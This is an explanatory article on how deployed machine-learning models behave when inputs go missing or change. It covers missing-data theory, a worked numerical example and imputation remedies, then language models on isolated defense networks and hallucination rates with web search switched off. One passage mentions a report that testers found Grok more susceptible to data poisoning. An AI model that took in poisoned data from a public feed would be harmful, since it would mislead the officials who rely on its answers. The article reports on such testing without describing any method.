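# Robustness of deployed AI models to missing or altered input sources

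## How a missing or changed input affects a prediction

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running it on past examples and adjusting those numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers. They then deploy it on new cases whose answers are not yet known. The model receives each case as a set of inputs. A hospital's risk model takes in blood pressure and laboratory results, a driving system takes in camera images, and a chatbot takes in a question and sometimes web pages found by a search engine. An input source is anything outside the model that supplies data to it while it is in use, such as a sensor, a database field, a data feed, a search engine, or an uploaded file.

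Developers train a model on the assumption that it will keep receiving the same inputs in the same form. That assumption can fail after deployment, when sensors break, suppliers change their units, or administrators install the model on a network with no internet connection. A missing input is one that the model was built to use but does not receive. An altered input arrives with a changed meaning, unit, format, coverage or delay. In both cases the model will often keep producing outputs, because it computes with whatever is in the input's place. The size of the resulting error depends largely on what is there and on how much information the remaining inputs share with the affected one.

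### Where inputs get lost

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces the inputs of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service will fail to renew. The pipeline, the software that carries data from the sources to the model, looks up each subscriber's age and country in a table of profiles, adds up listening events into a daily snapshot of activity, and translates payment-method codes into payment types.

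Each of these operations can fail differently. A single field, such as age, may come back empty. If the lookup (a "join", which matches records in two tables by a shared identifier) fails, every field from the profile table is missing at once. If the daily snapshot does not refresh, the model uses last week's listening data. Pipelines that process events as they happen can fall behind, so the most recent ones don't reach the model. Someone may edit the table that maps codes to payment types, so that the same code yields a different value. A software update may change how a group of inputs is calculated, at first for only some subscribers while engineers roll it out.

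Most models need a number for every input, so the last step before the model fills any gaps with a fixed default or an estimate (imputation). This hides much of the damage. In the streaming example, a failed join leaves some subscribers with no matching events, and the pipeline records their activity as zero. A subscriber who has really stopped listening also has an activity of zero, so the two records look identical even though only the subscriber who stopped listening is likely to leave.

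When an input fails silently, the output looks normal, and engineers and other software have no error message or empty field to act on, as they would with a reported loss. Colyer retells a case from Google in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, in which a request for data began to fail for part of the traffic and returned the error code -1. The input was an integer that could legally be -1, so no check caught the error. The system retrained its model every day on the previous day's traffic, so the model soon learned from the error codes too.

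Retraining on faulty inputs can make repairing them harmful as well. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen at Meta. If a new release of the Facebook app broke the sound, audio-related inputs would be wrong for everyone who had updated, and the next model would train on them. Performance would drop a second time once engineers fixed the sound, because the model would by then fit the broken data.

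The amount of missing data in a model's inputs is a poor guide to whether its predictions have suffered. Engineers at Meta received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values for an input fell by more than 30%, but there were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts. Shankar and colleagues explain that when a model has tens of thousands of inputs, some are almost always corrupt, and losing an unimportant one usually doesn't affect accuracy.

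The direct test would be to compare predictions with outcomes, but outcomes come late. A lender learns of a default months after making the loan. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) gives this delay as a reason why failures are hard to detect after deployment, and lists stale or corrupted inputs among the silent failures. In the meantime engineers have only the inputs, from which they cannot tell whether the world changed or only its recording did. Leest and colleagues set the activity counts to zero for a random half of the records, as a failed join might, and estimated the effect on the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A standard method that attributes such a change to the subscribers' behavior missed the true score by 0.16, while assuming no change would have missed it by 0.09. A method that attributes the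 change to faulty recording came within 0.05, but it was off by 0.41 when listening really had declined.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by cause. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data go missing.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the other two mechanisms with a survey that asks about age and income. If older people are less willing to state their income, and everyone has stated their age, income is missing at random because the chance of a gap depends only on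 values that the survey did record. If rich people withhold their income because it is high, income is missing not at random, since the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself.

The name "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the gaps do follow a pattern, which the recorded data suffice to correct for. If whether people state their income depends only on their age, an analyst can estimate the missing incomes from those stated by others of the same age. If rich people hide their incomes, the stated incomes are too low on average at every age, and an analyst can't tell from the survey by how much.

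A missing input can be useful evidence for a prediction. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency patient whose record does not show whether they take anticoagulants. Patients with a serious brain injury often cannot answer the question, so such an injury is more likely when the field is empty.

Rubin's scheme describes a single dataset, but deployment adds a second, which can differ from the first. Within the deployment data, a feed that shuts down permanently is missing completely at random, since every case loses it alike. The loss does harm because the feed was present throughout training. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) call this a missingness shift in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They define it as a change only in the mechanism that hides some of the inputs, while the true inputs and outcomes follow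 the same distribution in training and in use. It is a special kind of distribution shift, the general term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use.

The motivating example is incomplete vaccination data at a regional healthcare provider. Its records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while public health data put the true figure for the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy, and the records did not distinguish them from unvaccinated people. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly with no change in anyone's health.

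### The best prediction from what remains

Write Y for the outcome, X1 to Xd for the inputs, and M for the pattern of gaps, a string of zeros and ones in which a one marks a missing input. If the aim is to keep the average squared error as small as possible, the best prediction for a case with the pattern m is

E[Y | observed inputs, M = m],

the average outcome among all cases that share both the observed values and the pattern. Josse and colleagues write this out as one separate function per pattern. With d inputs there are 2^d patterns, so 20 inputs already give more than a million.

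A model trained only on complete data has learned only one of these functions, the one for when no inputs are missing. When an input is missing, someone has to fill in a value, and even a sensible value can give the wrong answer. Josse and colleagues show this with a single input X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to X² plus noise. When X is missing purely by chance, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. Filling in the average of X, which is 1/2, and squaring it gives 1/4.

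The discrepancy arises because squaring is a curved function, and averaging a curved function's outputs gives a different result from applying the function to the average input. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, bound the resulting loss in the best case, where the model for complete data is perfect and so is the estimate of each missing value from the observed ones. The loss is zero for linear functions, and it is small for others unless the function bends sharply in a direction in which the missing value is also hard to estimate.

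For curved functions, the remedy is to draw many plausible values for the missing input, run the complete-data model on each, and average the outputs. Josse and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible prediction if the gaps depend only on inputs that are always observed. The method fails if the fact that a value is missing carries information about the outcome. In another of their examples, Y equals X plus noise when X is present and 3X plus noise when it is missing. The best prediction for a missing X is then 3/2, but a model trained only on complete cases gives 1/2 when given the mean of X. No way of filling in X can recover the difference, because the multiplier 3 appears only in cases that the training data left out.

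### A worked example

Linear models avoid the trouble with curvature, which makes them convenient for measuring everything else. Take

Y = X1 + 2·X2 + noise,

where X1, X2 and the noise all have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is independent of the inputs, and the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.6. A developer trains on plenty of complete data and recovers the weights 1 and 2 exactly. Then X2 stops arriving, for everyone. The table shows the mean squared error for various substitutes. Its yardstick is the error from using no inputs at all and always predicting the mean of Y. That error equals the variance of Y, which is 1 + 4 + 2·(1·2·0.6) + 1 = 8.4.

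| What the model receives in place of X2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The current X2 (nothing lost) | 1 |
| An estimate from X1, namely 0.6·X1 | 3.56 |
| Nothing, after refitting the model on X1 alone | 3.56 |
| The mean of X2, which is 0 | 5 |
| (No model: always predict the mean of Y) | 8.4 |
| A default of -1 | 9 |
| A stale X2 whose correlation with the current one is a | 1 + 8(1 - a) |

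With both inputs, the only prediction error is the noise, which has variance 1. Estimating X2 from X1 leaves an error in X2 with variance 1 - 0.6² = 0.64. The model multiplies X2 by 2, so this error adds 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 to the mean squared error, for a total of 3.56. Refitting the model on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of 2.2, which is its old weight of 1 plus 2 × 0.6 for the part of X2 that it predicts. The refitted model makes the same predictions as the original model does with the estimated X2. Liu, Zachariah and Stoica (2019) point out in *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* that this equivalence holds for linear models in general. A developer who can no longer retrain the model can therefore get the same result by estimating the missing input.

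Replacing X2 with its mean ignores the information X1 gives about X2. The model still gives X1 a weight of 1, which was right only when X2 was also available, and the error is 4 + 1 = 5.

Replacing X2 with the default of -1 raises the error to 9, which is worse than ignoring both inputs. Losing X2 adds 4 to the error, as it does when the mean is used, and bias adds another 4 because every prediction is now too low by 2. The default looks like an ordinary reading because it is only one standard deviation below the mean of X2. A default of -999 would raise the error to about four million, and someone would soon notice. If the fault affects only a tenth of the cases, the average error over all cases rises from 1 to 1.8, even though the error in the affected cases is still 9.

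A stale input is an old reading used in place of a current one. If the old reading still has variance 1 and its correlation with the current value is a, the difference between the two has variance 2(1 - a). Multiplying this by 4 and adding the noise gives the formula in the table. The old reading is a better substitute than the mean if a exceeds 0.5, and better than the estimate from X1 only if a exceeds 0.68. If the correlation shrinks by a tenth each day, the old reading is still the best substitute in the table after three days (a = 0.73), but the estimate from X1 is better after four days, and even the mean is better after seven. Part of the harm comes from giving an old reading the weight of a fresh one. A developer who knows a can multiply the old reading by a before using it. The error is then 5 - 4a², which is never worse than the error from using the mean.

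A change of units has a similar effect. If X2 starts to arrive in centimeters instead of inches, every value is 2.54 times too large and the error is 4 × 1.54² + 1, or about 10.5. No information is lost, however, and dividing by 2.54 would restore the original values.

The example may be more favorable than real cases in two ways. First, its inputs are positively correlated. With a correlation of -0.6, the effects of X1 and X2 on Y partly cancel, and the variance of Y is only 3.6. Filling in the mean of X2 still produces an error of 5, so even this cautious choice is now worse than using no inputs. Zhou and colleagues prove that when two inputs offset each other strongly enough, a linear model that loses one of them can do worse than the constant guess by an arbitrarily large factor.

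The example's figures are also averages, so they don't show what happens in unusual cases. If all the variables follow a normal distribution, the 3.56 for the estimate from X1 becomes about 1.9 when the lost X2 is at its mean and 16.7 when it is three standard deviations away. Liu and colleagues designed a predictor that shifts toward more cautious weights when the remaining inputs suggest that the lost one is extreme. In simulations with 1,000 training cases, it cut the error on extreme cases by 71% but raised the error on the rest by 30%. On ten years of air-pollution data, it cut the error on extreme cases by at most about 11%, but the error on the rest barely rose. Whether the predictor is worth using depends on how much worse a large error is than several small ones.

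### What a developer can do

The most common way to handle a missing input is imputation, which fills the gap with a substitute value. The developer has to know in advance how the lost input relates to the others, and has to trust that the relation still holds. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that almost any way of filling gaps, however crude, leads to the best possible predictions if a sufficiently flexible model then trains on unlimited data with gaps filled in the same way. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) traces this result to the condition that one can still work out from the filled-in record which values were missing. A default that is also a valid reading, like the -1 at Google, violates this condition. The result also doesn't cover a model trained on complete data, because it requires training on data with filled gaps.

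A missingness indicator is an additional input that equals 1 when a value is missing. The pipeline must flag missing values, and the training data must include some, because an indicator that was always 0 in training has no meaningful weight. A linear model trained on such data can use the indicator to cancel the bias from a default of -1, but not to raise the weight of X1 from 1 to 2.2 when X2 is missing. That adjustment requires a model in which the indicator can change the weights of other inputs.

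Indicators have a further advantage when the rate of gaps changes. Zhou and colleagues show that if gaps occur at random or depend only on inputs that are always present, the change alters the best predictor without indicators but not the best predictor with them. But if gaps carry information about the outcome, a model that relies on that information can make errors when the reasons for the gaps change. Catoire and colleagues treat using or ignoring the pattern of gaps as a choice between two targets. A model that uses the pattern is more accurate as long as the pattern's relationship to the outcome stays the same. A model that correctly ignores the pattern is unaffected by the shift, but building one requires stronger assumptions about why data are missing.

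Training with gaps means deliberately hiding inputs during training. The developer needs to know which inputs are likely to fail, how often, and which fail together. Suppose that in the worked example the developer replaces X2 with its mean in a random half of the training cases, with no indicator to mark the replacement. The fitted weights become about 1.73 and 1.56. The error is then 3.78 when X2 is missing, down from 5, and 1.34 when it is present, up from 1. If X2 never fails, this training only makes the model less accurate.

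A model trained with one pattern of missing inputs can fail when the pattern changes. Zhou and colleagues consider two inputs that are exact copies of each other. In training, one is almost always missing and the other almost always present, so the model relies only on the second. If the pattern reverses in use, the model does no better than a constant guess, even though the first input carries the same information. Some evidence suggests that more general training carries over to new patterns of missing inputs. In *A Modulation Layer to Increase Neural Network Robustness Against Data Quality Issues*, Abdelhack, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built neural networks whose weights depend on which inputs are present. They trained the networks on surgical records with natural gaps, then removed more values and whole inputs. Overall, these networks held up better than ones that relied on imputation.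 Source dropout applies the same idea to systems with several sensors by hiding entire sources at random during training.

A developer can also train one model for each pattern of missing inputs. In the worked example, this means keeping a second model with a weight of 2.2 on X1 and switching to it when X2 fails. Each model is trained to give the best prediction for its pattern, and as Catoire and colleagues note, this works whatever the reason for the gaps. It requires a list of the patterns that will occur and enough training cases for each. That is manageable for a system with three or four sources, but not for one with hundreds of separate fields, and rare patterns will have too few cases to learn from.

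A fallback replaces the input or the model with a second source, a simpler model, a human decision, or a safe stop. Someone has to measure beforehand how well the substitute performs, and something has to trigger the switch, which a silent failure does not do. This is one reason Leest and colleagues want a way to estimate current accuracy without waiting for outcomes, so that engineers can decide when to switch and whom to warn.

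Abstention means declining to answer or act because a needed input is absent. The developer has to decide in advance how large an error is worse than no answer. An operator who can tolerate a mean squared error of 4 would let the model in the example use an estimate from X1, but would withhold predictions that use the mean of X2. False abstention means declining although the needed input is present and valid. For example, a check that treats every -1 as an error code will also reject true readings of -1.

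## Language models on isolated networks

Administrators sometimes cut off a model's inputs on purpose. Governments keep secret files on isolated, or air-gapped, networks, which have no connection to the public internet. Since 2024, US agencies have been installing commercial language models on these networks. Most of what a language model can report about the world comes from its training text, but commercial chatbots also use other inputs while answering, such as web search results, live data feeds, and the output of tools that run on the developer's servers. On an isolated network, these inputs are unavailable unless someone supplies substitutes from inside the network.

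A language model on an isolated network lacks access to outside sources for every question, and the people installing it know this in advance. They can therefore choose substitutes before anyone uses the model, which engineers cannot do when a source fails silently. Companies and agencies have publicly described many of these substitutes but have published very little about how accurate models are when using them.

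### How the models got there

In May 2024, Microsoft became the first company to place a language model in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the model was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and that the agencies could use it on top-secret information. The project took 18 months, and about 10,000 people could in theory get access. The model was static, meaning that it could read files but did not learn from them or from the internet. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive who described the system, said the reason was secrecy, because a model that learned from its users' questions might later reveal them.

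Anthropic's Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that the two companies operated the software platform and cloud servers on which Claude ran. In February 2026, a defense official confirmed that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reports that Claude had been the only model available there until then. This can be true only of commercial models on the military's own systems, because Microsoft's model already served the intelligence agencies, and SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* describes CamoGPT, a military tool that has no web access but can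 process classified information.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Department uses impact levels to rate how sensitive the data in a cloud system may be. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 is for secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

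A company may sign an agreement before its model is in use. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight companies were still settling details and that the Department had given no date for when the models would be available. Claw Times, a secondary source, quotes the Pentagon as saying in March that Grok was "onboarded but not yet being used" in classified work.

### Which services keep web access

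Many more people use GenAI.mil, a separate portal that the Department opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that all three have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. In July, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley* that the portal already hosted models at Levels 6 and 7, but the same article quotes the Department's AI chief as still "looking at" higher classification levels for it. Edwards probably confused the portal with the May agreements.

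The three services on GenAI.mil differ in how much of the web they can access. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes Gemini as grounded in Google Search, which gives it access to current pages. A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for search and ChatGPT for working with text. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, has a feature that an OpenAI source described to DefenseScoop as "Offline Search".

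| Service | Data it may handle | What is public about web access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified | Uses Google Search |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified | "Offline Search" |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified | Department promised data from the social network X in 2025 but did not mention it at launch |
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | Top secret | None |
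| Claude through Palantir and Amazon | Classified | No access described |
| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Secret and above | No access described |

Offline search falls between live search and no search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a commercial feature of this kind, which some regulated customers have by default. ChatGPT searches an index of pages that OpenAI copied earlier. Some pages are missing from the index, and others are older than the live version. OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular page, and the results may not include the date of the copy. Users may not see a label saying that their search is offline.

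The DefenseScoop source added that ChatGPT Mil's version gives detailed citations and can be refreshed with new information. If it otherwise resembles the commercial feature, a logistics officer who asks about a port closure could get a well-cited answer from a page copied before the port closed. This would be a stale input and, without a date or label, a silent failure. A missing page is less dangerous because ChatGPT may report that it cannot open the page or ask the user to upload it.

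### What isolation removes

The usual replacement for web search is retrieval from a local library. In German's description, staff first convert internal files, some of them in unusual classified formats, into searchable text. Software then indexes each passage by meaning, so that a question can match a passage that uses different words. When a user asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses the passages for that answer but does not learn from them.

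A local library covers far less than the web, and someone has to build it. GAMECHANGER, a search tool for unclassified defense policy, for example, holds just over 50,000 documents. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, began moving it into GenAI.mil in June 2026. Much of what a classified library might contain is unavailable to it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes the deputy secretary's complaint that outdated classification procedures are "trapping vital data in stovepipes", and cites a backlog of about 140 million pages that exist only on paper.

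Secrecy rules also determine which documents are missing. In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf, and the system answers from the reports she is allowed to read. If one ship is on a mission so sensitive that only a few people may see the report about it, her count will be one too low, and nothing in the answer will show the error. The report is not missing at random, so giving the system more of the documents she is allowed to read would not correct the count.

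**Live feeds.** Live news, prices, weather reports and social media posts also stop arriving. An isolated network can still carry its own feeds, such as new intelligence reports. Staff can bring in outside data on inspected storage media, or engineers can install a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Both methods add a delay. A one-way link also cannot send a query to an outside search engine, so somebody has to decide in advance what to copy, and users will find nothing on subjects that nobody expected to matter.

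A chatbot often uses other programs for parts of a task, such as running code or looking up an address. Many of these programs run on servers belonging to the developer or another company. On an isolated network, engineers have to install an equivalent or do without, and any data in the installed tool will become outdated unless someone replaces it.

The model itself is usually a hosted service too, so an isolated network cannot reach it. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a talk about putting an AI service into production on an isolated defense network, explains that the language model must then run on local hardware, which limits its performance. If the model invents facts, engineers cannot simply switch to another company's online model. How agents behave when a tool call fails is a separate problem that also arises on connected networks.

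The developer of an online chatbot can use usage data to count errors, study conversations that users report, and correct a fault for everyone at once. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it can't see or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic had an interest in stressing this, since the government had accused it of interfering in how the military used its technology. Still, one would expect these limits on a network that the developer can't reach.

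The people on the network must then do the monitoring. German mentions Arize AI, a company whose software tests retrieval systems and checks their answers for errors. But operators of secure systems often set them to delete questions and answers at the end of each session, to keep classified information from accumulating. Unless operators save a protected record, this also deletes the evidence they would need to notice that the model keeps making the same mistake.

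A developer can replace an online model overnight, but on an isolated network someone has to approve the new version and bring it in. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) summarizes a statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that updating Claude requires approval from both the government and the cloud provider. Until both approve, users keep the old version, including any faults the developer has since fixed.

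The resulting delays vary. Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4 went live more than a year after OpenAI released the model to the public. In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model". Security reviews slow down unclassified systems too. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and OpenAI expected to deploy it in early July. It opened at the end of August with GPT-5.4 Terra, when OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 Terra.

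Changing to a different company's model takes longer still. When the Pentagon was considering dropping Claude in February 2026, sources quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) estimated that the military could need three months or more to get a similarly powerful tool back on its classified networks. Replacement is slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to disconnect the old model from each system it serves and the new one has to pass security reviews. Users who spent months learning which of the old model's answers to check also have to learn the new model's characteristic errors. A model can therefore be a fallback for another on an isolated network only if administrators have installed and approved it beforehand.

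### Grok and the feed from X

Grok is the clearest case of a product whose advertised strength depends on an outside input. It is built into X, the social network Musk also owns. In December 2025, the Department of War promised users "real‑time global insights from the X platform" in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, and called this a decisive information advantage.

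That promise concerned GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. xAI's announcement, *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), repeats the promise for GenAI.mil users, then says that xAI would supply a family of government-adapted models for classified work. The passage on classified work also mentions "real-time insights" for the warfighter but does not name X or any other source for them.

There is no known public statement on whether Grok receives data from X on a classified network, in what form, or with what delay. The May 2026 announcement does not mention data feeds for any of the eight companies. It is unclear whether Grok receives X data even on the unclassified portal. When the Department of War launched Grok there in August 2026, it listed reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks" among the features, but did not mention X or live data. The feed may still exist, since a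 press release need not list every feature.

Engineers could in principle copy posts from X into a classified network over a one-way link. This would preserve some of the value, but inspection at the boundary would delay the posts, which are most useful in the first minutes of an event, before any official report exists. The copy would hold only the accounts or topics that someone had selected. It might also keep posts that their authors had since deleted or corrected, unless the link carried those changes too. With no feed at all, Grok would have to rely on its training data and the local library like any other model. A buyer who preferred it for its live information would then need to compare it with its competitors again.

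Losing the feed would also remove a risk, since anyone can post on X, including an adversary who wants to mislead the US military. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 15, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that government testers had found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts a model's data sets. The report does not show that the testers used live posts, but a model with that weakness would be poorly suited to a feed that anyone can post to.

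### Systems for connections that come and go

A ship or a forward command post may have a network connection in the morning and none in the afternoon. Military planners call such conditions DDIL, for denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited. According to Nextgov, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and large amounts of computing power.

One solution is to run everything locally all the time. In mid-2026 the US Navy cleared EdgeRunner AI's platform, EdgeRunner OS, for data up to the secret level. According to *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem*, a Polish report on the decision from Spider's Web, the software keeps the model, manuals, maps and procedures on a device or a local server. It uses smaller, specialized models instead of one large general one. The company trained one of them, EdgeRunner 20B, on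 military data and technical documentation. Such a model may handle the Navy's abbreviations better than a commercial chatbot, but it will probably do worse on subjects outside its specialty.

BigBear.ai, a defense analytics company, has a local device that gives users cloud-hosted models when they have a connection and switches to models on the device when they don't, as ExecutiveBiz described in July 2026. The device can handle data above the secret level, but the company's cloud configurations stop at Impact Level 6, so the wider choice of cloud models is apparently unavailable for the most sensitive work even with a connection.

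Choosing between these designs involves much the same trade-off as training with gaps. Users of an always-local system give up the larger model even when they could reach it, but an outage does not change how their questions are answered. BigBear.ai's users get the larger model while it is available, but when the connection fails they have to work with a different one, which may make mistakes they have not learned to expect. The device would need to show clearly which model is answering. ExecutiveBiz does not compare the two models' accuracy.

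Spider's Web points out that in a conflict an adversary will try to jam satellites, radio links and GPS. The fallback model would then often be used during attacks, when the situation is changing fastest and the documents stored on the device are most likely to be out of date. A test that cuts the connection at random hours in peacetime would make the fallback look better than it is.

### The case for isolation

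The main reason to accept these drawbacks is to keep both documents and users' questions secret. An analyst who searches the web for an obscure airfield reveals to the search company that someone in her office is interested in it. Removing the connection prevents this without relying on each user to judge which searches are safe. Keeping secret documents in a library, and out of the model's training data, also lets administrators give each user only the files she is cleared to see. A model trained on all the files might reveal the contents of any of them to a user who asked the right question.

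A locally installed model also keeps working when the internet or the developer's service fails, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it in the middle of an operation. The same isolation means the military has to wait for corrections, so the value of this stability depends on how serious the uncorrected faults are.

The third advantage is that the inputs stay fixed. A chatbot with web search may find different pages tomorrow, so testing it today only partly predicts how it will answer next week. On an isolated network, testers can hold the model, the tools and the library constant, ask the same questions before and after an update, and attribute any difference to the update. To keep this advantage, administrators have to record every change to the library. Testers also have to repeat the questions as the library grows and the model's knowledge goes out of date.

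### What is public about testing

Most of the testing that officials and companies have described concerns security. Microsoft's GPT-4 was already answering questions when Manson reported on it, though the intelligence agencies had yet to test and accredit it. The Navy gave EdgeRunner an Authority to Operate, which formally permits a system to run after it has passed security procedures but does not certify that its answers are correct.

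The most detailed public account is about GenAI.mil, which is not a classified system. A former defense official told Nextgov that preparing a model for the portal involves compiling the data it will use and anticipating what users may ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The official did not describe any tests of accuracy, though anticipating users' requests could be a first step toward them.

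Anthropic stated in its court filing that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them on classified networks, but the filing does not show what the Pentagon tests. In her March letter, Warren asked whether the Department had put Grok through the usual test and evaluation process for defense purchases, and how it planned to integrate Grok into classified systems. In a second letter, on July 6, Warren (2026) asked what internal testing the Department performs "to compare the accuracy and soundness of models" from different providers for a particular use, and how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She noted that the only evidence of success in the Department's May announcement was the amount of use of GenAI.mil, with more than 1.3 million people and tens of millions of prompts.

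Warren requested answers to the second letter by July 20, in unclassified form where possible. There is no known public reply, though the Department may have answered privately. Even a full answer might not cover the effect of isolation, because her accuracy question asks how providers compare without specifying the conditions. The model that does best with live search may not do best with a small local library. To find out, testers would have to run the models on the isolated network, or on a copy with the same documents and tools, and include questions whose answers are missing from the library or out of date.

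## Language models with search switched off

Anyone with access to a language model can estimate part of what it would lose on an isolated network by asking it the same questions with and without web search. Developers also run this comparison for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with the model, explains that ChatGPT can search the web by default but that many requests from other companies' software do not use search. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the card's error rates are out of date, but it is still useful because it covers five models on the same prompts, with and without search.

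### The same prompts in both conditions

The prompts came from two public tests. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as a person or a place, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had another model, o3, list the factual claims in each answer and then search the web to mark each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Each cell shows the rate with search, then the rate without it.

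| Model | Broad concepts | Specific objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1.9 / 3.1 | 2.1 / 7.8 |
| o3 (older) | 4.5 / 5.9 | 5.1 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 24.2 |
| o4-mini (older, smaller) | 3.1 / 2.3 | 4.1 / 9.6 | 5.1 / 37.7 |

Turning off search increased errors most in biographies. Almost a quarter of o3's biographical claims were wrong without search, compared with about one in 17 when it was on. The loss was small on broad concepts, where o4-mini made slightly fewer errors without search. This is probably because training text explains a concept such as inflation thousands of times, while a particular person's first job may appear on only a handful of pages. What a model retains from training can substitute for search, as X1 did for X2 in the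 worked example, but it works well only where the two overlap.

Among the older models, o4-mini made slightly fewer errors than o3 on all three kinds of prompt when search was on. With search off, its error rate on biographies was much higher, at 37.7% against 24.2% for o3. Search had made up for the smaller model's poor recall of facts about individual people, so a buyer who compared the two with search on would have picked the wrong one for an isolated network.

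On biographies, switching search off raised o3's error rate by 18.5 percentage points and gpt-5-thinking's by only 2.7, but both rates rose about fourfold. Whether GPT-5 relies less on search than o3 did therefore depends partly on whether one compares absolute or relative increases. The absolute increase matters more to someone checking the answers, because it determines how many more false claims they will meet.

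The grading may overstate the benefit of search because the grader also searched the web. It could find the same mistaken page that a model with search had copied from and mark the error as true. Graders of this kind are also imprecise. On a different set of prompts, human reviewers agreed with a similar OpenAI grader about 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the grader had usually caught errors that the humans missed. Grading noise might explain a rise from 0.7% to 1.1%, but a rise from 5.7% to 24.2% is too large for that.

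The best-known claim about GPT-5's accuracy, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, is that the thinking version's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. That test used prompts typical of ChatGPT's users with search on, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is without search. Comparing its result with the figures above for answers without search would mix the effect of search with the effect of different questions.

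### When the user chooses the fact

When a model writes a biography, it chooses which facts to include and can leave out what it cannot recall. It doesn't have that choice when a user asks a specific question. SimpleQA tests this situation with questions that have short factual answers. OpenAI gave results for seven models without web access. The last column is 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

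| Model, without search | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |

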